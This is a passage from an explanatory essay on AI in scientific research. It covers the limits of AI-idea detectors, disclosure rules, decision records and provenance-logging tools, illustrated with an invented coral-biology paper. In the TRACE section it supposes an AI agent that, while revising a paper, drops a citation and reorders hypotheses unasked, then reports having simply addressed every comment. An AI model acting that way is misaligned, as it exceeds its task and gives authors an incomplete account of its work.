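In their ethics statement, Rajendhran and colleagues describe the detectors' predictions as statistical estimates that "must not be used by themselves as conclusive evidence" of AI use, though a busy editor might be most tempted to use them that way. They also say they don't intend their work for invalidating anyone's writing, whether or not an AI assisted with it. They can't enforce these limits, since anyone can download the model.

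The same problem arose for prose detectors in the same month, when the writer Vauhini Vara accused the winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African writing of generating the winning story with an LLM. The winner responded publicly. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily (2026) used the dispute to discuss what a claim of "accuracy" means for a tool's output on a single text.

The chance that a flagged paper contains AI-generated ideas depends on how common such papers are among the submissions, as well as on the detector's accuracy measured across a collection of texts. At the rates above, 59% of flags are right if one paper in ten has AI-generated ideas, but only about 11% are if one in 100 does.

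The ethics statement does not rule out using a flag as one piece of evidence among several. Several pieces make a stronger case only if they are independent, and the most readily available ones aren't. If a reviewer complains that the coral paper cites unnamed studies and IdeaLens then flags it, the editor may treat the complaint and the flag as separate evidence. But unnamed sources are one of the features linked to high AI scores, so the same vague paragraph may have prompted both. A second opinion from a general-purpose model has the same drawback, because these models tend to cite similar features.

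Drafts, notes and chat logs are better evidence, because they show how the work happened instead of how the finished text reads. But honest authors often don't have them. If the biologist thought of her hypothesis on a dive boat and told nobody, she can't prove it, and an editor's polite request for evidence would put her in nearly the same position as an accusation would.

### Judging the work instead of its source

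Some people want editors to worry less about where an idea came from. If tidal currents protect coral, they do so no matter who suggested it, and measurements on the reef will settle the question better than any analysis of the manuscript. On this view, the biologist owes her readers a sound test and an honest account of how she used AI.

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026) takes a similar position on the grounds of accountability. It argues that AI research agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. The scientists who use them therefore have to oversee them, disclose their role in the research and answer questions about it. Disclosure lets readers assign credit and repeat the work, and it gives investigators a document to start from if something goes wrong.

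Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed disclosure. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, opens the essay by disclosing his own use of AI. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples of earlier computer use in mathematics, search for legal precedents, recall words from their definitions and help with the bibliography, but he wrote all the text himself. A reader learns from this which parts of the content an AI helped to find, which they could not learn from the number a detector returns.

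Mathematics suits this position unusually well, because a reader can check a proof without knowing who thought of it. Soundness is harder to judge in other fields. The introduction to a series on publishing at Proofs and Prompts, the site that published Kretschmer's essay, raises the concern that AI makes papers easy to produce while refereeing remains laborious. A detector appeals to an overworked editor because it sorts papers by source for a few cents each, whereas judging one properly takes an expert an afternoon.

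AI can't yet make that judgement reliably. In *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, the research institute Ai2 found that small changes to the set-up led to very different verdicts. An editor who gave up on detecting AI ideas and asked a model to rate their novelty instead would still get an unstable verdict.

Disclosure also has critics. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* objects to treating AI use like a conflict of interest, which authors only have to declare. It argues that handing a task to an AI is a decision about method, so researchers should have to explain why they trust the system with it. University of Turku's *"We used AI for editing" is not enough* similarly proposes Validity-Oriented Informed Disclosure (VOID) for biomedical research, in which authors would describe how their use of AI could have affected the validity of their findings.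 For example, an AI literature search tends to miss certain kinds of work. If the biologist relied on one to conclude that nobody had studied coral in tidal channels, her readers would need to know, even if the hypothesis was entirely her own.

Disclosure also doesn't make a paper easier to check. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* found that disclosure rates are rising, but that papers with an AI disclosure don't reliably share their code or data, even when the disclosure names the tool and describes its purpose. "Sound and disclosed" is two requirements, and enforcing disclosure does little to ensure that a paper is sound.

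#### When the idea may be somebody else's

The source of an idea matters most if the idea belongs to a third person. 天道 (2026) describes such a case in *AIが見つけた酵素に生物学者が「自分の研究では」と疑問*, an article on a Japanese popular-science site. Anthropic announced that Claude had found a group of unusual enzymes. A biologist who had been studying the same enzymes then asked whether Claude had recognised their importance on its own or under the influence of unpublished research that the biologist had shown it.

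Even a perfect idea detector couldn't settle the biologist's suspicion, because it can only label an idea as a person's or an AI's. If the suspicion were right, the idea would have passed from a person through an AI to other people, and neither label would show whom to credit. Checking whether the finding is sound wouldn't help either. Any evidence would be in records of what the biologist typed and what the system that found the enzymes had access to.

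According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, some people think it is a mistake to treat an AI as a discoverer, since new knowledge comes from joint work and a growing set of tools. They may be right that few discoveries have a single source. But the biologist is asking only whether the unpublished work influenced the result, and the person who did that work has good reason to care about the answer.

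### Writing down decisions as they happen

If the answer is in the records, researchers could keep better ones. Trattner (2026), of the University of Bergen, proposed this in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published in *PLOS Biology* on 3 December. AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, but journals ask whether researchers used AI, not which choices it shaped. Trattner wants researchers to keep a short record as they work so that other people can check those choices.

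*Who did the thinking*, from the UC OSPO Network, a University of California network that supports open-source work, reviewed 547 environmental science papers from 2024 to 2026 that used LLMs. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which approaches it had suggested or which of these the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised.

*Disclosure is not documentation* distinguishes a brief statement that an author used AI from a structured account of how they used it. The brief statement is often enough for help with spelling and grammar. The structured account lists the task, the model, the kind of prompt, what the author did with the output and how a person verified it.

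For the coral paper, a decision record might look like this invented one:

| Date | Decision | What the AI contributed | What the biologist did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Question | Listed six open questions about heat-resistant coral | Ignored the list and chose tides, because of a pattern she had seen while diving |
| 9 March | Hypothesis | Suggested that moving water carries off toxins | Accepted it as something to test |
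| 21 March | Study sites | Proposed comparing two reefs | Rejected both because their depths differed, and chose four others |
| 2 September | Conclusion | Drafted a claim about all five species | Limited the claim to the two species in which the effect held |

An editor can get four separate answers from the record, whereas IdeaLens would give this paper one verdict. One of those answers shows that the biologist has to disclose the source of her hypothesis. The record also preserves the suggestions she rejected, which are some of the best evidence of her own judgement. No detector could recover them because they never reached the finished paper.

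A record kept during the work is more reliable than a statement written at submission. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* points out that researchers use AI informally at many stages and may later be unable to reconstruct exactly what they did. By September, the biologist could easily have remembered the toxin hypothesis as her own.

### What the logging tools record

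Some tools automate part of this. Rajendhran and colleagues cite two of them, F(AI)²R and DraftMarks, as work on logging the writing process.

Florian Krebs developed F(AI)²R at a centre of the German Aerospace Center in Augsburg. It records work sessions in a logbook, grades claims on a "verification ladder", and links activities to people and AI agents in a provenance graph. According to F(AI)²R's *User contributions*, none of these alone lets a reviewer see what the human author contributed. The project therefore also keeps an append-only log of Krebs's contributions, so he can add entries but not rewrite old ones.

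Such a record could show which agent carried out a step and what the person did, but it is useful only if someone outside the project can test it. F(AI)²R's *Provenance verification* (2026) states, "A graph that no one can challenge is decoration." According to the note's own disclosure, an AI agent drafted it under Krebs's direction. The records also need proofreading. The list of agents in F(AI)²R's *Provenance graph* gives the human author two names, Florian Krebs and "TBD", and the second looks like a leftover placeholder.

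*DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that logs a writer's prompts to an AI and shows traces of them in the finished document, in forms borrowed from paper such as eraser crumbs and faint leftover text. The researchers want teachers, reviewers and other readers to see where the human effort went and what the AI did. Georgia Tech quotes one person who realised that small AI choices can "subtly reshape what I'm trying to say".

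This is good evidence of how the text was drafted, but much weaker evidence of how the research was done. If a chatbot gave the biologist her hypothesis in March and she opened DraftMarks in September, the tool would show her typing it in herself.

A forerunner, *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023), stored writers' prompts and showed the AI's influence through highlighting and a timeline. Writers valued seeing that influence. But the project left *non-repudiation*, undeniable proof of who produced a passage, to future work. An editor investigating a complaint needs such proof, even though writers can study their own habits without it.

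*TRACE* (2026) deals with research in which an AI agent does much of the work. (The University of California network has a separate protocol with the same name.) Suppose a coauthor asks an agent to revise a paper in response to reviewers' comments, and the agent also drops a citation and reorders two hypotheses. Normally the revision would enter the manuscript once the agent reported that it had addressed every comment, and nobody would have decided on those two changes. Under *TRACE*, the coauthor sees a list of the agent's important choices, then accepts, returns or refuses the work in her own words. The record keeps her decision and reasons under her name.

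This comes closest to the definition of ideas that Rajendhran and colleagues use, since it records who decided what the paper says. But it depends on the agent listing all its choices and the coauthor reading the list. *TRACE* also lets researchers authorise an agent to accept work within stated limits. The researchers remain accountable for what it accepts, but the record then shows that they delegated a decision, not that they thought about it.

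### What a log can leave out

A log is better evidence of what the AI did than of what the person did. If the biologist records that an AI suggested her hypothesis, an editor can believe her, because she gains nothing by saying so. But if her log shows no AI involvement in the hypothesis, the editor has to trust that the log is complete. Append-only files prevent her from changing an entry later, but she might have asked a different chatbot on her phone and not recorded it.

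Many researchers would be tempted to conceal their use of AI. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey that asked 5,000 researchers whether they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Among mid-career researchers, 17% said they had, and another 47% said they hadn't but would be willing to. Researchers may feel worse about concealing that a hypothesis came from AI than about concealing help with a paragraph, but the source of a hypothesis is also easier to conceal.

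A detector is one of the few checks on this kind of omission, because its verdict is based on the paper, not the log. If IdeaLens flags a paper whose log credits every decision to a person, the editor has reason to ask questions. The flag doesn't show that the log is false, and a careful log with dated drafts and rejected suggestions should usually outweigh it.

Letting an AI keep the log saves time but adds another source of error. In *Stay traceable*, the publisher Frontiers advises authors to record prompts, model versions and dates, and offers a prompt that asks the AI to write the log entry at the end of each session. The AI can list the prompts accurately enough, but it must interpret the exchange to judge whether its suggestion or the author's reply settled a point, and it has no access to what the author was thinking.

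A full log of several months of chats would also be too long for most editors to read, and it might contain confidential data or ideas for the biologist's next three papers. In its draft principles for a global reporting standard, the International Science Council (2026) calls for less reporting of minor assistance than of AI use that replaces a researcher's decisions, and for a common structure that different fields can adapt. Under a rule like that, the biologist would record the hypothesis and the choice of reefs but leave out the hundred times an AI fixed her grammar. She would still have to decide which suggestions were important, often before she knew how the study would turn out.
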